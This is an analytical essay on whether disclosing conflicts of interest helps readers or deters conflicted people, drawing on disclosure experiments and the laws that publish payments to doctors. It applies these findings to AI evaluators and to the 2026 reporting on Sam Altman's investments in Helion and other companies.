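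*US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* reports that people's trust in their own doctors fell by 2.7 per cent after the database opened, even though few of them knew anything about their own doctor's payments. The drop is small, but it probably affected doctors who had taken no payments as well as those who had. If the public heard only that AI evaluators often have ties to developers, people might likewise trust all evaluators slightly less without learning which ones deserved less trust.

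People don't have to search for disclosures that are sent to them directly. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues) tested letters telling patients about their doctors' financial relationships. Patients who received the disclosures knew more about these relationships, but their trust in the doctor and the hospital did not change significantly.

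### Ties that nobody declares

Readers cannot discount for a conflict of interest that an author leaves out. Research on technology companies is a close comparison for AI, because several of the same companies are involved and they control much of the data. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's website named more than a thousand recipients of its research funding or fellowships, while only 472 publications by independent academics acknowledged money from Meta. This is weak evidence of concealment, since one person may write several papers or none, but it suggests that someone should check individual papers for undisclosed funding.

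In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X within the period for which each journal requires disclosure. They found such ties for 49 per cent of the papers, but only 20 per cent mentioned a tie anywhere, including in the acknowledgements or an author's listed employer.

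Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had ties, compared with 49 per cent overall. In this field, then, readers learn almost nothing about whether a paper has ties from a declaration of "no competing interests".

The most common tie was past collaboration, which many authors may not regard as a conflict. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore call these ties "disclosable" and do not assume that each one is a conflict of interest. But their search of public records also missed many ties, finding only 14 per cent of the years of company funding listed on the CVs of academics who had edited the papers.

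The editors and reviewers who were supposed to catch conflicts often had similar ties. Editors with disclosable ties handled 35 per cent of the papers that had an academic editor, and about 30 per cent of the 82 reviewers whose names were public had such ties. None of these ties appeared in the published papers, though reviewers may have told the editors privately. In AI testing, OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark was also disclosed late.

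Even complete declarations would not let readers correct for everything. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that industry ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave, but they cannot show that company money caused this pattern. If it did, readers could discount every funded paper by the right amount and still not learn what the research that went unfunded would have found.

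### RAND's attempt to make reviewers use disclosures

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper that ranks ways to protect AI systems from theft and attack, shows a more careful way of telling reviewers about conflicts of interest. Several of its authors work at RAND, an American research organisation. Three others work at Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers and governments, and two of those three co-founded the company and own shares in it. Another author co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring AI agents.

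The paper's unusually detailed disclosure statement lists the recommendations that could expand the market for each company's services, and discloses that Irregular's staff helped design the research. RAND gave the whole statement to the peer reviewers, who had no financial interest in the organisations the recommendations might affect. It asked them whether the method could systematically favour the conflicted parties and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

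The statement justifies this procedure by referring to research "demonstrating" that telling reviewers about conflicts "sharpens their scrutiny of methodology and conclusions". It cites no such research, and none of the paper's 63 references is a study of disclosure to reviewers. In the trial at the *Annals*, reviewers who saw declarations scored methods at 2.88 on average, against 2.80 for those who did not, and scored how well the results supported the conclusions at 2.97, against 2.88. They were slightly more lenient, though differences this small could be due to chance. Studies in which readers call conflicted research less credible do not show closer scrutiny either, since people can distrust a paper without examining it more closely.

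RAND's procedure may still work better than the one at the *Annals*. RAND's reviewers were told which conclusion each interest favored and had specific questions to answer, while the journal's reviewers received a declaration with no instructions. John and colleagues themselves suspect that reviewers need more than a reminder that a conflict exists. The idea is sensible, but nobody seems to have tested it, although Gekker and colleagues present it as proven.

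A reviewer could use such a disclosure when checking the paper's rankings. Two proposals close to Irregular's business, audit protocols and standards for expert security testing, ranked second and third for cost-effectiveness. Each proposal's cost-effectiveness was its average importance score divided by the effort it would take, then divided by one more than the number of existing projects with the same aim. Outside experts scored importance and effort, but the research team counted the existing projects.

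The proposal for security testing standards scored 1.27, which put it third. If the team had counted no existing projects and a reviewer found one, the score would halve to about 0.64 and the proposal would drop to sixth. A recount might just as well confirm the ranking. Without the disclosure, a reviewer would have less reason to check this number in particular.

### An experiment for AI regulators

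None of these studies tested officials who oversee AI companies. Officials can learn from experience to discount information from conflicted sources heavily, as Gujarat's pollution regulator did with audit reports it knew to be worthless. But AI regulators have little such experience, so an experiment testing them would have to supply the right answers.

It could give AI regulators' staff safety reports whose faults the organisers already know. Half of the reports would be sound, and half would contain an error that favours the developer, such as a conclusion stronger than the test results allow. All of them would come from an evaluator with a financial tie to the developer. Each assessor would receive one of four versions at random:

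1. The report alone.
2. The report and a short declaration of the financial tie.
3. The report and RAND-style questions about whether the method or conclusions favour the developer.
4. The report, the declaration and the questions.

Comparing the first two versions would show whether an ordinary declaration helps, and comparing the last two would show whether it adds anything once assessors have good questions to answer. The trial at the *Annals* could not separate useful discounting from needless suspicion, because nobody knew which manuscripts were biased. Here the organisers could count the faulty reports that assessors caught and the sound ones they rejected.

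Suppose the declaration led assessors to catch 50 per cent of faulty reports instead of 30, but also to reject 40 per cent of sound ones instead of 10. Among 100 reports of each kind, they would catch 20 more faulty reports and reject 30 more sound ones. If accepting a faulty report does four times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, the declaration prevents 80 units of harm and causes 30. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, it prevents 20 units and causes 30.

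The main difficulty is finding enough assessors. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the share of faults caught from 30 to 50 per cent, the experiment would need about 93 readings of faulty reports for each version. An equal number of readings of sound reports would bring the total to 744 across all versions. Few agencies could supply 744 qualified people, and if each person read several reports in a row, the declarations would stand out more than in ordinary work. Agencies could pool their staff and spread the readings over several months.

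A regulator could also copy the *Annals* trial in its daily work by giving each report to two assessors and showing only one of them the conflict-of-interest declaration. The official who makes the final decision would always see it. Comparing the two assessors' judgments would show whether declarations change assessments at all, though not which assessor was right.

Supporters of disclosure would be right about trained readers if assessors given both the declaration and the questions caught more faults than those given only the questions, without rejecting many more sound reports. If the questions worked just as well alone, regulators should concentrate on asking better questions. The case for declarations would rest on their other uses, such as deterrence and checking by outsiders.

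## Does having to disclose change how conflicted people behave?

If disclosure deters conflicts of interest, as its supporters expect, it could protect the public even when nobody reads the declarations. The coin-jar advisers slanted their advice further when they had to disclose, but they could not refuse the payment that created their conflict. Many real advisers can, as when a doctor turns down dinner with a drug company, and an AI evaluator can sometimes turn down a developer's fee.

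### Advisers who could refuse the conflict

In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) gave some advisers this choice. Each adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and knew exactly how many were filled in. An anonymous partner saw only nine of the dots, received the adviser's suggestion, and earned $5 for estimating the number of filled dots to within 10.

In the first experiment, advisers could not avoid the conflict. They earned $5 if their partner guessed too high and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. As with the coin jars, advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose their incentive. They overstated the number by 92 on average, compared with 29 for advisers whose incentive stayed secret.

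In the second experiment, advisers could choose to earn $5 if their partner was accurate, which created no conflict, or $10 if the partner guessed at least 100 too high. Without disclosure, 63 per cent of advisers chose the conflict, but only 33 per cent did when they would have to disclose it. With disclosure, the average overstatement fell from 62 to 8, and the share of partners who got the answer right rose from 14 to 35 per cent. Advisers who refused the conflict earned less, averaging $1.79 compared with $3.33 for those who accepted it. About three-quarters of those who refused gave an ethical reason.

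The third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added a group who could decide for themselves whether to disclose.

| | No disclosure | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 39% | 16% | 24% |
| Advisers who overstated by 100 or more | 30% | 10% | 18% |
| Partners who estimated correctly | 30% | 51% | 52% |
| Partners' average earnings | $1.49 | $2.53 | $2.59 |

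The difference between 16 and 24 per cent could be chance, so voluntary disclosure may have worked as well as mandatory disclosure, probably because silence was conspicuous. All 65 advisers who refused the conflict chose to say so, and the experimenters told partners when an adviser had declined to disclose. Silence is easier to miss in ordinary life. Sah and Loewenstein cite research showing that films not shown to critics before release earn more than films with bad reviews, because some people don't take the missing reviews as a warning.

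Disclosure helped in the third experiment only by reducing how many advisers were conflicted. Advisers who accepted the conflict overstated the number by 144 on average without disclosure and by 146 with mandatory disclosure. Under mandatory disclosure, partners with a conflicted adviser earned 36 cents on average, compared with $2.93 for partners whose adviser had refused the conflict. The warning was therefore almost useless to the partners who received it, though the disclosure rule protected many others.

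Advisers who kept their conflicts did not become more biased when they disclosed them. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that moral licensing is weaker among people who chose their conflict, because they find it harder to see themselves as honest people in a situation they couldn't avoid. The groups were small, with 14 conflicted advisers under mandatory disclosure in the third experiment, so the experiments could have missed some licensing.

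### Penalties and reputations

People who can't or won't give up a conflict might still behave better if they risked a penalty for bad advice. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) paired 202 students as investors and advisers. The investor had to predict a hidden number between 1 and 100 and could stake up to 100 points on being within 10 of it. The adviser knew the number lay between 26 and 50, so the honest suggestion was 38, the middle of that range. But if the investor staked anything, the adviser earned more the higher the investor's prediction was.

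Some investors could also choose in advance to fine their adviser. If their investment failed, they would pay 10 points to take 25 points from an adviser whose suggestion had been more than 10 away from the true number. The table shows how far the average suggestion was from 38.

| | No fines | Fines possible |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict not disclosed | 20 | 20 |
| Conflict disclosed | 15 | 10 |

Only disclosure and fines together clearly reduced the bias. Disclosure alone had no significant effect, perhaps because investors could choose not to invest. Of the investors who knew about the conflict but couldn't impose fines, 22 per cent staked nothing, while every investor who didn't know about it staked something. Those who knew and still invested corrected the advice far too little, as in the other experiments.

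The advisers seem to have responded more to the threat of a fine than to the number of points they were likely to lose. Only 15 per cent of the investors who knew about the conflict chose to impose fines, so the average adviser stood to lose at most 3.75 points. Raising the investor's prediction by 20 would have earned the adviser 8 points. Advisers could not know how few investors would choose fines and may have expected far more.

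Reputation did not have the same effect. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy had advisers estimate the value of two jars of coins for clients who had to pick one. An adviser earned 75 cents for each client who hired them and another 50 cents if the client picked jar A. Clients rated their advisers from one to five stars, saw the average ratings before hiring anyone, and favoured advisers with more stars. Without disclosure, the 50-cent bonus made little difference to advisers' estimates of a jar's value. With disclosure, it raised them by about 52 cents, roughly 3 per cent of what a typical jar held.

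Clients who knew about the bonus were also more likely to pick jar A, and they did not rate their advisers significantly lower. Every adviser had the same conflict, so disclosure gave clients no reason to prefer one adviser to another. Deck and Tracy add that the bonus was small compared with what advisers earned from being hired, and that a larger bonus might have led to different behaviour.

Cain and Banker object that the favourable experiments make lying unrealistically obvious, and their objection fits Church and Kuang's study well. In that study, an adviser who suggested 58 knew that the number could not be above 50. Once an investor chose to impose fines, the experimenters applied the rule automatically, without anyone having to prove that the adviser had acted in bad faith. Church and Kuang acknowledge that real penalties are much less certain.

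Cain and Banker make a similar point about an experiment by Koch and Schmidt, in which disclosure reduced bias among advisers with reputations to protect. Clients in that experiment could often tell from the feedback they received that an adviser had deliberately lied. Disclosure made Deck and Tracy's advisers more biased, but their clients could seldom be sure that an adviser had lied, because anyone can honestly misjudge a jar of coins. Cain and Banker also doubt Sah's finding that disclosure improves advice where the norm is to put clients first. In some of those studies, the medical advisers knew which option was better for the client, while the financial advisers could claim an honest mistake.

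But disclosure can fail even when advisers lie deliberately. The advisers in the first dot experiment knew the exact answer, so those who overstated it were lying on purpose, and disclosure still made them behave worse. They faced no penalty, and their partners had no way to catch them. Detection and punishment seem to matter more than whether the adviser intends to mislead.

The objection is weaker against the experiments in which advisers could refuse the conflict. Bias can be unconscious, but a person who accepts a fee knows it, and the payment usually leaves a record. Still, the advisers in *Nothing to Declare* also knew the right answer, so accepting the conflict meant deciding to profit from a lie. An evaluator who expects to stay objective regardless of who is paying has less reason to feel uneasy about a contract. None of these experiments tested advisers who could both refuse the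 conflict and plausibly defend their advice. Doctors who take money from drug companies are in that position, because they can usually find a medical reason for the drug they prescribe.

### Laws that publish payments to doctors

In July 2009, Massachusetts began requiring drug companies to report meals and consulting payments of $50 or more that they gave the state's doctors, and it published the reports in a searchable database. A national law followed and led to the Open Payments database. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* dates the start of nationwide reporting to August 2013, about a year before the first data appeared. Under both laws the companies do the reporting, so a doctor cannot hide a payment by failing to disclose it.

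Chao and Larkin's *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* (2022) and Guo, Sriram and Manchanda's *Let the Sunshine In* (2020) both examine prescribing in Massachusetts. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda also studied payments under the national law in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (2021). An earlier study by Pham-Kanter and colleagues, reported in American Medical News (2012), examined a 2004 law in Maine. All four studies compare doctors whose payments became subject to disclosure with doctors whose payments did not, or did at a different time.

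| Law | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maine, 2004 | New Hampshire and Rhode Island | Little difference in prescribing of brand-name antidepressants and statins (cholesterol drugs) |
| Massachusetts, 2009 (Chao and Larkin) | Teaching-hospital doctors in California, Illinois, New York and Pennsylvania | Brand-name prescriptions down about 20%; no clear change in generics |
| Massachusetts, 2009 (*Let the Sunshine In*) | Doctors just across the border in neighbouring states | Brand-name prescriptions down 31–56%, depending on the drug; generics down 25–33% |
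| National publication (Guo and colleagues) | States whose disclosure laws began at different times | No significant change in average payments for diabetes drugs; possible rises for costly drugs and heavy prescribers |

Chao and Larkin's appendix, *Regulating Conflicts of Interest through Public Disclosure*, illustrates the comparison using drugs on sale throughout the study. Massachusetts doctors wrote an average of 1.01 prescriptions a month for each brand-name drug before the law and 0.94 afterwards, while the average in the other states rose from 0.85 to 0.91. If the Massachusetts average had risen by the same amount, it would have reached 1.07, so doctors there wrote about 12 per cent fewer prescriptions than expected. The 20 per cent figure comes from the full analysis, which covers more drugs and allows for each doctor's usual habits.

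That figure depends heavily on the method. On a logarithmic scale, which measures proportional changes, the fall shrinks to between 1 and 2 per cent. It returns to about 12 per cent when the researchers leave out drugs that a doctor rarely prescribed. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* describes an analysis of fewer doctors and drugs that found a fall of about 4 per cent. Prescribing probably fell, but the size of the fall is very uncertain.

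The timing supports deterrence. Prescriptions began to fall before the state released any payment data, so patients and hospital managers could not have been reacting to the data. Chao and Larkin conclude that some doctors may have given up payments to avoid looking biased. They could not observe this directly, because they had no payment records from before the law.

Other changes in Massachusetts might explain part of the fall. Many teaching hospitals restricted drug marketing in the same years, but allowing for their policies reduces the estimate only slightly. The state also expanded health insurance from 2006, but that should, if anything, have increased prescribing. It is harder to rule out the effect of the disclosure law's own limits on some gifts and on meals away from the workplace. Doctors may have accepted fewer restaurant meals because of those limits rather than because disclosure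 embarrassed them, and comparing Massachusetts with other states cannot separate the two effects.

The other Massachusetts study, based on one large insurer's claims, found much bigger effects, but it also found a puzzling drop in prescriptions for generic drugs. Makers of generics do not usually pay doctors, so disclosure should have left generic prescriptions unchanged or increased them as doctors switched. According to INFORMS's *Are Disclosure Laws Having an Impact on the Physician Pattern of Prescribing* (2020), the researchers suspect that doctors began to watch themselves for over-diagnosis. Something unrelated to disclosure may also have reduced prescribing of all kinds on the Massachusetts side of the border. If it cut all prescriptions by 30 per cent, and prescriptions for a particular drug halved, disclosure would have reduced the remaining prescriptions for that drug by only about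 29 per cent. Chao and Larkin found no drop in generics at teaching hospitals, which makes a statewide cause less likely but does not rule out one that affected this insurer's patients.

Maine's law may have achieved little because it created no searchable public database, so doctors there had less reason to expect that patients or colleagues would see the payments they received. Other differences between the states could also explain the contrast, but it fits the idea that disclosure deters people only when they expect others to see what they disclose.

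Guo and colleagues measured only what happened when the data went online, so their national result does not necessarily contradict the Massachusetts ones. Companies and doctors had already known for months that publication was coming, and doctors who were going to give up payments may have done so before then. The study therefore shows that publication itself had little further effect on average, but it cannot show how many doctors the prospect of publication had deterred.

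Companies may also have learned from the database. *From symbolism to substance* (2025), a comparison of state and national laws, starts from the theory that visible payments make companies more cautious. But Manchanda suggested to Medical Xpress (2019) that companies could now see what their rivals paid each doctor, and seemed to move money towards the doctors most loyal to them. A public list of AI evaluators' clients could similarly help developers by showing them which evaluators already depended on their money.

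More recent work has not settled the matter. Because the national law covered every state, researchers have had to look for unusual comparison groups. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* compares nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whom the law began to cover in 2021, with doctors, whom it already covered. It notes that earlier studies linked the law to fewer brand-name prescriptions, but only for certain drugs and places. A 2026 review, *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, calls the evidence on payments mixed.

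### When disclosure deters

The experiments and field studies suggest that disclosure deters a conflict of interest if the person can avoid it, expects somebody to hold it against them, and would lose more by hiding it than by giving it up. Suppose a developer offers an evaluator a $50,000 consulting contract that the evaluator would have to disclose. If disclosure would lose the evaluator $80,000 of other work, the evaluator does better to refuse. If it would lose them only $30,000, they do better to accept and disclose.

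If the evaluator could hide the contract, with a one-in-ten chance of discovery and a $20,000 penalty, hiding it would cost $2,000 on average. An evaluator who cared only about money would then take the contract and say nothing, however damaging disclosure would have been. With the same chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $500,000 to make refusing the contract the better choice. Advisers in the experiments with mandatory disclosure could not hide their conflicts, but researchers who publish scientific papers often can, as the many undeclared ties in social media research suggest.

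The drug payment laws largely avoid this problem by requiring the payer to report. AI regulators could likewise require developers to publish every payment to an evaluator, something California's law does not require. Anyone could then compare an evaluator's declaration with the developer's list. Hiding a contract would be much harder, so the penalty for trying could be less extreme.

Disclosure may deter small conflicts better than large ones. Sah and Loewenstein hope for the reverse, that people will be more embarrassed to disclose a tempting gift like a free holiday than a small one like free pens. But in the survey by Barrios and colleagues, a fee a hundred times as large reduced trust only a little more. Chen and colleagues (2019), cited in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, found that in states that published payments to doctors, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100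 and rose for those who had accepted more. UCLA Anderson Review likewise reports that the doctors who received the most after the Massachusetts law did not change their prescribing. This is partly because the researchers grouped doctors by what they received after the law, so anyone who gave up payments could not be in the best-paid group. Even so, Chao and Larkin suggested that eliminating these conflicts might require outright bans.

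Disclosure is unlikely to deter anything when an AI company's founder has their wealth in its stock. The founder could sell, but that might mean giving up control of the company, and few would do that to avoid disclosing. Everyone already knows that founders own shares, and many investors want them to, so founders lose little respect by declaring them. Founders can be punished under securities law for misstating their holdings, but this only makes the declaration accurate. The founder most resembles the advisers in the first dot experiment, who could not escape their conflict and gave worse advice when they disclosed it. The comparison is imperfect, because disclosing a conflict that everyone already knows about may not make the founder feel any freer to act on it.

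Disclosure could discourage a founder from taking a new stake in a chip supplier or a customer, if the founder must report the stake and faces a real penalty for leaving it out. The founder can decline such a stake, the board may not expect it, and it isn't a sign of commitment to the company. Disclosure would have less effect if the founder expected the stake to make them much richer.

An evaluator choosing funders has more freedom than a founder, but how much depends on who else will pay. In the dot experiment, advisers who refused the conflict earned about half as much as the others. An evaluator that refused every developer's money could lose its whole income, and perhaps its access to the models.

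It is also unclear who would penalize an evaluator for taking developers' money. Developers choose many of the evaluators and are unlikely to mind. Readers may mind, but if nearly every evaluator takes the money, disclosure gives them no way to choose a less conflicted one, as with the advisers in the reputation experiment. An evaluator that refused the money would stand out and have good reason to advertise its refusal, as all 65 advisers did in the voluntary group. Governments could reward evaluators with no developer funding by giving them contracts or giving their findings more weight.

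Disclosure might also push funding into forms that the rules do not cover. An evaluator could stop taking fees from a developer and instead accept free computing time, or early access to a model that competing evaluators cannot test. If the rules covered only cash, the evaluator would appear less conflicted while remaining just as dependent on the developer.

If a common fund or a government paid for evaluations, an evaluator could turn down a developer's contract and stay in business, and evaluators that accepted one would find it harder to say they had no choice. Disclosure may therefore work best as a deterrent where evaluators already have another source of income.

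## What disclosure has revealed about AI company leaders and investors, and what followed

In 2026 the public learned much more about who gains financially from two of the leading AI companies, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude). At OpenAI, most of the information was about chief executive Sam Altman's outside investments and came from journalists and a lawsuit. Anthropic published its own information because it wanted to sell shares to the public, and US law requires companies to describe their ownership and finances first.

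OpenAI's and Anthropic's records are hard to compare because hostile lawyers questioned OpenAI's leaders under oath, while Anthropic's own lawyers worked on its filing. If OpenAI looks worse, that may be partly because people with a reason to find fault have examined it more closely.

### How Altman's investments became known

Altman has stakes in hundreds of start-ups, a portfolio he built while at Y Combinator, which funds new companies. Some of those start-ups later struck deals with OpenAI. He owns no direct share of OpenAI, which paid him a salary of $66,000 in 2024. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), summarizing a Wall Street Journal investigation, points out that boards of public companies, by contrast, usually restrict a chief executive's outside investments and pay partly in the company's own shares.

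OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to the Journal, directors were uneasy about how little they knew of his investments, and some felt they could not tell how he might gain from deals he was making for the company. He returned within days, and a new board took over. It tightened the rules on conflicts of interest and set up an audit committee to review them, but OpenAI did not publish the details.

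The old board had the power to act on a conflict but felt it lacked the information. The new board may have had both the power and the information, but outsiders could not tell because they did not know what Altman had declared or what the committee did about it.

More came out in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in California. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, accused OpenAI's leaders of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers showed the court a list putting Altman's holdings in companies that had done business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. The companies included the payments firm Stripe and the chip maker Cerebras, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Most of the money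 was in Helion, a nuclear fusion start-up. Altman confirmed that he owned about a third of the company, a stake worth roughly $1.65 billion in late 2025, GeekWire reported from the trial.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that his stake in the company was worth almost $30 billion, a figure that had not been public before. He had invested none of his own money, according to Newsday (2026). Musk's lawyer confronted him with a private journal entry from 2017 that read, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). The entry shows that he thought about money, as company founders often do, but not that money changed any particular decision.

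Brockman's ties to Altman may matter more for oversight. He has stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. The American Bazaar reports that Altman gave him a $10 million stake in the family office in 2017. Musk's side alleged that these interests compromised Brockman's independence. The concern is reasonable, because Brockman chaired OpenAI's board until the day it dismissed Altman, so for years he helped supervise a chief executive who had given him a valuable gift.

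The trial produced facts that two and a half years of public argument had not, because witnesses were under oath and lawyers could follow up on vague answers. Musk was a competitor with his own conflict of interest, as OpenAI repeatedly pointed out, but the shareholdings he brought up are real.

### The Helion proposal

Helion hopes to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, which nobody has yet made commercially viable. Altman chaired its board from 2015 and invested $375 million in the company in 2021. OpenAI is a natural customer because its data centres need a lot of power.

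According to the Journal, Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, part of a funding round of about $1 billion. The company was short of cash and behind on its technical promises. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. Altman also asked SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that was then finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, to back Helion.

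The table gives a rough idea of what he stood to gain, assuming he kept the same shares throughout and their value rose in line with the company's. The June 2026 valuation comes from *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (Mathur, 2026).

| Funding round | Value of Helion | Approximate value of Altman's stake |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $5.4 billion | $1.65 billion |
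| Proposed, with $500 million from OpenAI | about $35 billion | about $10 billion |
| June 2026, without OpenAI | $15.5 billion | about $4.6 billion |

OpenAI would have received about 1.4 per cent of Helion for its $500 million, while Altman's stake would have gained almost $9 billion on paper. He could not have sold at that price immediately, and the valuation might not have lasted, but his financial interest in the deal was still many times larger than OpenAI's.

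Altman testified that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. When Musk's lawyer asked what that meant, he said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". Someone recused only from those steps can still influence a deal. According to the Journal, Altman still proposed the investment and pressed for it. He also told the court that securing energy and computing power took up "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI, and decisions about other energy suppliers affect how much OpenAI might buy from Helion.

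Even in his absence, someone else with a stake in Helion could have taken part in OpenAI's decision. Mathur names Brockman as another Helion backer, but whether Brockman took part is not public.

Some employees who reviewed the proposal doubted Helion's technology. The Journal reported that some also stayed out of an internal channel for discussing it because they feared their messages might end up in court. In the dice experiments, strangers found it hard to reject an adviser's recommendation once they knew he would profit from it. OpenAI's staff had to assess a recommendation from the head of their own company. Those who avoided the channel cited a fear of lawsuits, but the effect would be similar if employees with doubts kept those doubts out of the written record.

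Even so, OpenAI turned the investment down. The safeguards may have worked, since this is what should happen when a board knows about a conflict and the conflicted person stays out of the vote. The price may also have been too high for anyone to accept. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI has not published the committee's reasoning.

OpenAI did make a different deal with Helion, for the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power by 2035. Altman said in court that OpenAI had never bought or received any power from Helion, that a 2024 agreement allowed it to do so later, and that he did not know the details of a second agreement from March 2026. He left Helion's board that month. Helion then cited its power contract with OpenAI when talking to possible investors, according to the Journal, and raised $465 million in June.

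On the table's assumptions, the June round added about $3 billion to the value of Altman's stake. It is impossible to say how much of that increase came from OpenAI's promise, since demand for electricity was rising fast and Helion had reported technical progress. But a contract with a famous customer can raise a supplier's value much as an investment can, and a conflict rule that covers only investments would not cover such a contract.

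Altman helped negotiate a $200 million data deal between OpenAI and Reddit, the discussion site, while he owned a significant stake in Reddit. He testified that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. If so, the board knew about this conflict and decided that his knowledge was worth the risk. Supporters of disclosure want boards to be able to make this kind of choice. Outsiders would find the decision easier to trust if the board had explained at the time how it checked the price.

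### What the inquiries have and have not found

On 8 May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman to ask how OpenAI handles conflicts of interest. Its evidence came almost entirely from the Wall Street Journal and Reuters, which supports the argument that journalists can use a disclosure even when the public cannot. The committee asked for a briefing from a company officer about the audit committee and for documents going back to 2015, both by 22 May. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reported that Altman had to testify, but the letter contains no such demand. The committee said it was concerned that executives might use charitable funds to inflate the value of companies they own, and it did not ask about the safety of OpenAI's models.

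Four days later ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine OpenAI's filings with special care before it went public. The Decoder counts only six, a figure that probably came from an early press report. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* lists all ten states, including those six, and Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) also refers to Montana's attorney general and nine others.

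The attorneys general accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest". According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*, they also complained that his finances have "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's because he owns no direct share of the company. The Helion figures suggest that shares in OpenAI would not have aligned them much more closely. If Altman had owned 5 per cent of OpenAI and it had lost the whole $500 million, his part of the loss would have been $25 million, compared with a possible gain of almost $9 billion on Helion.

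Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his ties to other companies. Former directors criticised Altman's honesty in their testimony, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). Altman told the court that he believed he was honest and trustworthy. Taylor and the former directors could both be right about his investments, because Taylor joined the board only after Altman's dismissal, and Altman may have declared more to the new board than to the old one. Taylor's testimony is the best available evidence of what the present board knows, but he has a reason to defend the arrangement because he is responsible for it.

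The jury sided with OpenAI later in May after deliberating for less than two hours, and Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk knew about the plans for a for-profit company and sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict therefore does not settle whether Altman engaged in self-dealing. Neither the House committee nor the SEC appears to have published any finding on his investments by early December 2026.

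Publicity may have had some effect even without a finding. The Journal also reported that Altman had approached Stoke Space, a rocket company, about a partnership or takeover by OpenAI. His husband had invested in Stoke through the family office, a link nobody had reported before. After reporters asked, people close to OpenAI said the talks were no longer active. The talks might have ended anyway, so this is only weak evidence that publicity deterred a deal.

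The most useful document would be OpenAI's own stock-market filing, which is not yet public. OpenAI sent the SEC a confidential draft on 8 June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*. A company does not have to publish such a draft until about two weeks before it begins presenting the shares to investors. In September Altman said that OpenAI would not list in 2026, explaining that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an ill-advised moment (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). The delay also postpones the public filing. Under the proposals to make large private companies report to investors, OpenAI could not put off disclosure by delaying its listing.

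### What related-party rules cover

US securities rules already cover the kind of conflict that Altman has. Under the main rule, Item 404 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, a public company must report any deal worth more than $120,000 in which an insider has a material interest. Insiders are directors, senior executives, holders of more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares, and close relatives of any of these. The company must name the insider, give the size of the deal and of the insider's interest, and describe how it reviews such deals. A company going public must report deals from roughly the past three years.

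If OpenAI goes public, it will probably have to report its power agreements with Helion, because Altman owns so much of Helion. It will also have to explain the review policies it has kept private since the new board adopted them. Investors and the House committee would get an answer to one of their main questions.

The rule has gaps, though. It covers only deals that a company has made or is currently proposing, so a proposal that the company turned down, such as the Helion investment, might never be disclosed. It also generally exempts an interest that consists only of a seat on the other company's board, a stake of under 10 per cent in it, or both. A chief executive could own 4 per cent of a supplier worth $20 billion, a stake of $800 million, and the company might not have to disclose it. Altman has hundreds of small stakes, many of which could be exempt for this reason.

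These rules exist to protect investors, so in practice an interest usually counts as material only if it could affect the value of the company's shares. Suppose the head of safety testing at an $850 billion company owns $3 million of shares in a data-centre firm that will profit if the next model comes out on time. The sum is trivial to an investor, and the head of safety testing may not be senior enough to count as an insider. But the holding could be the most important financial fact about the company for somebody deciding whether to believe the test results.

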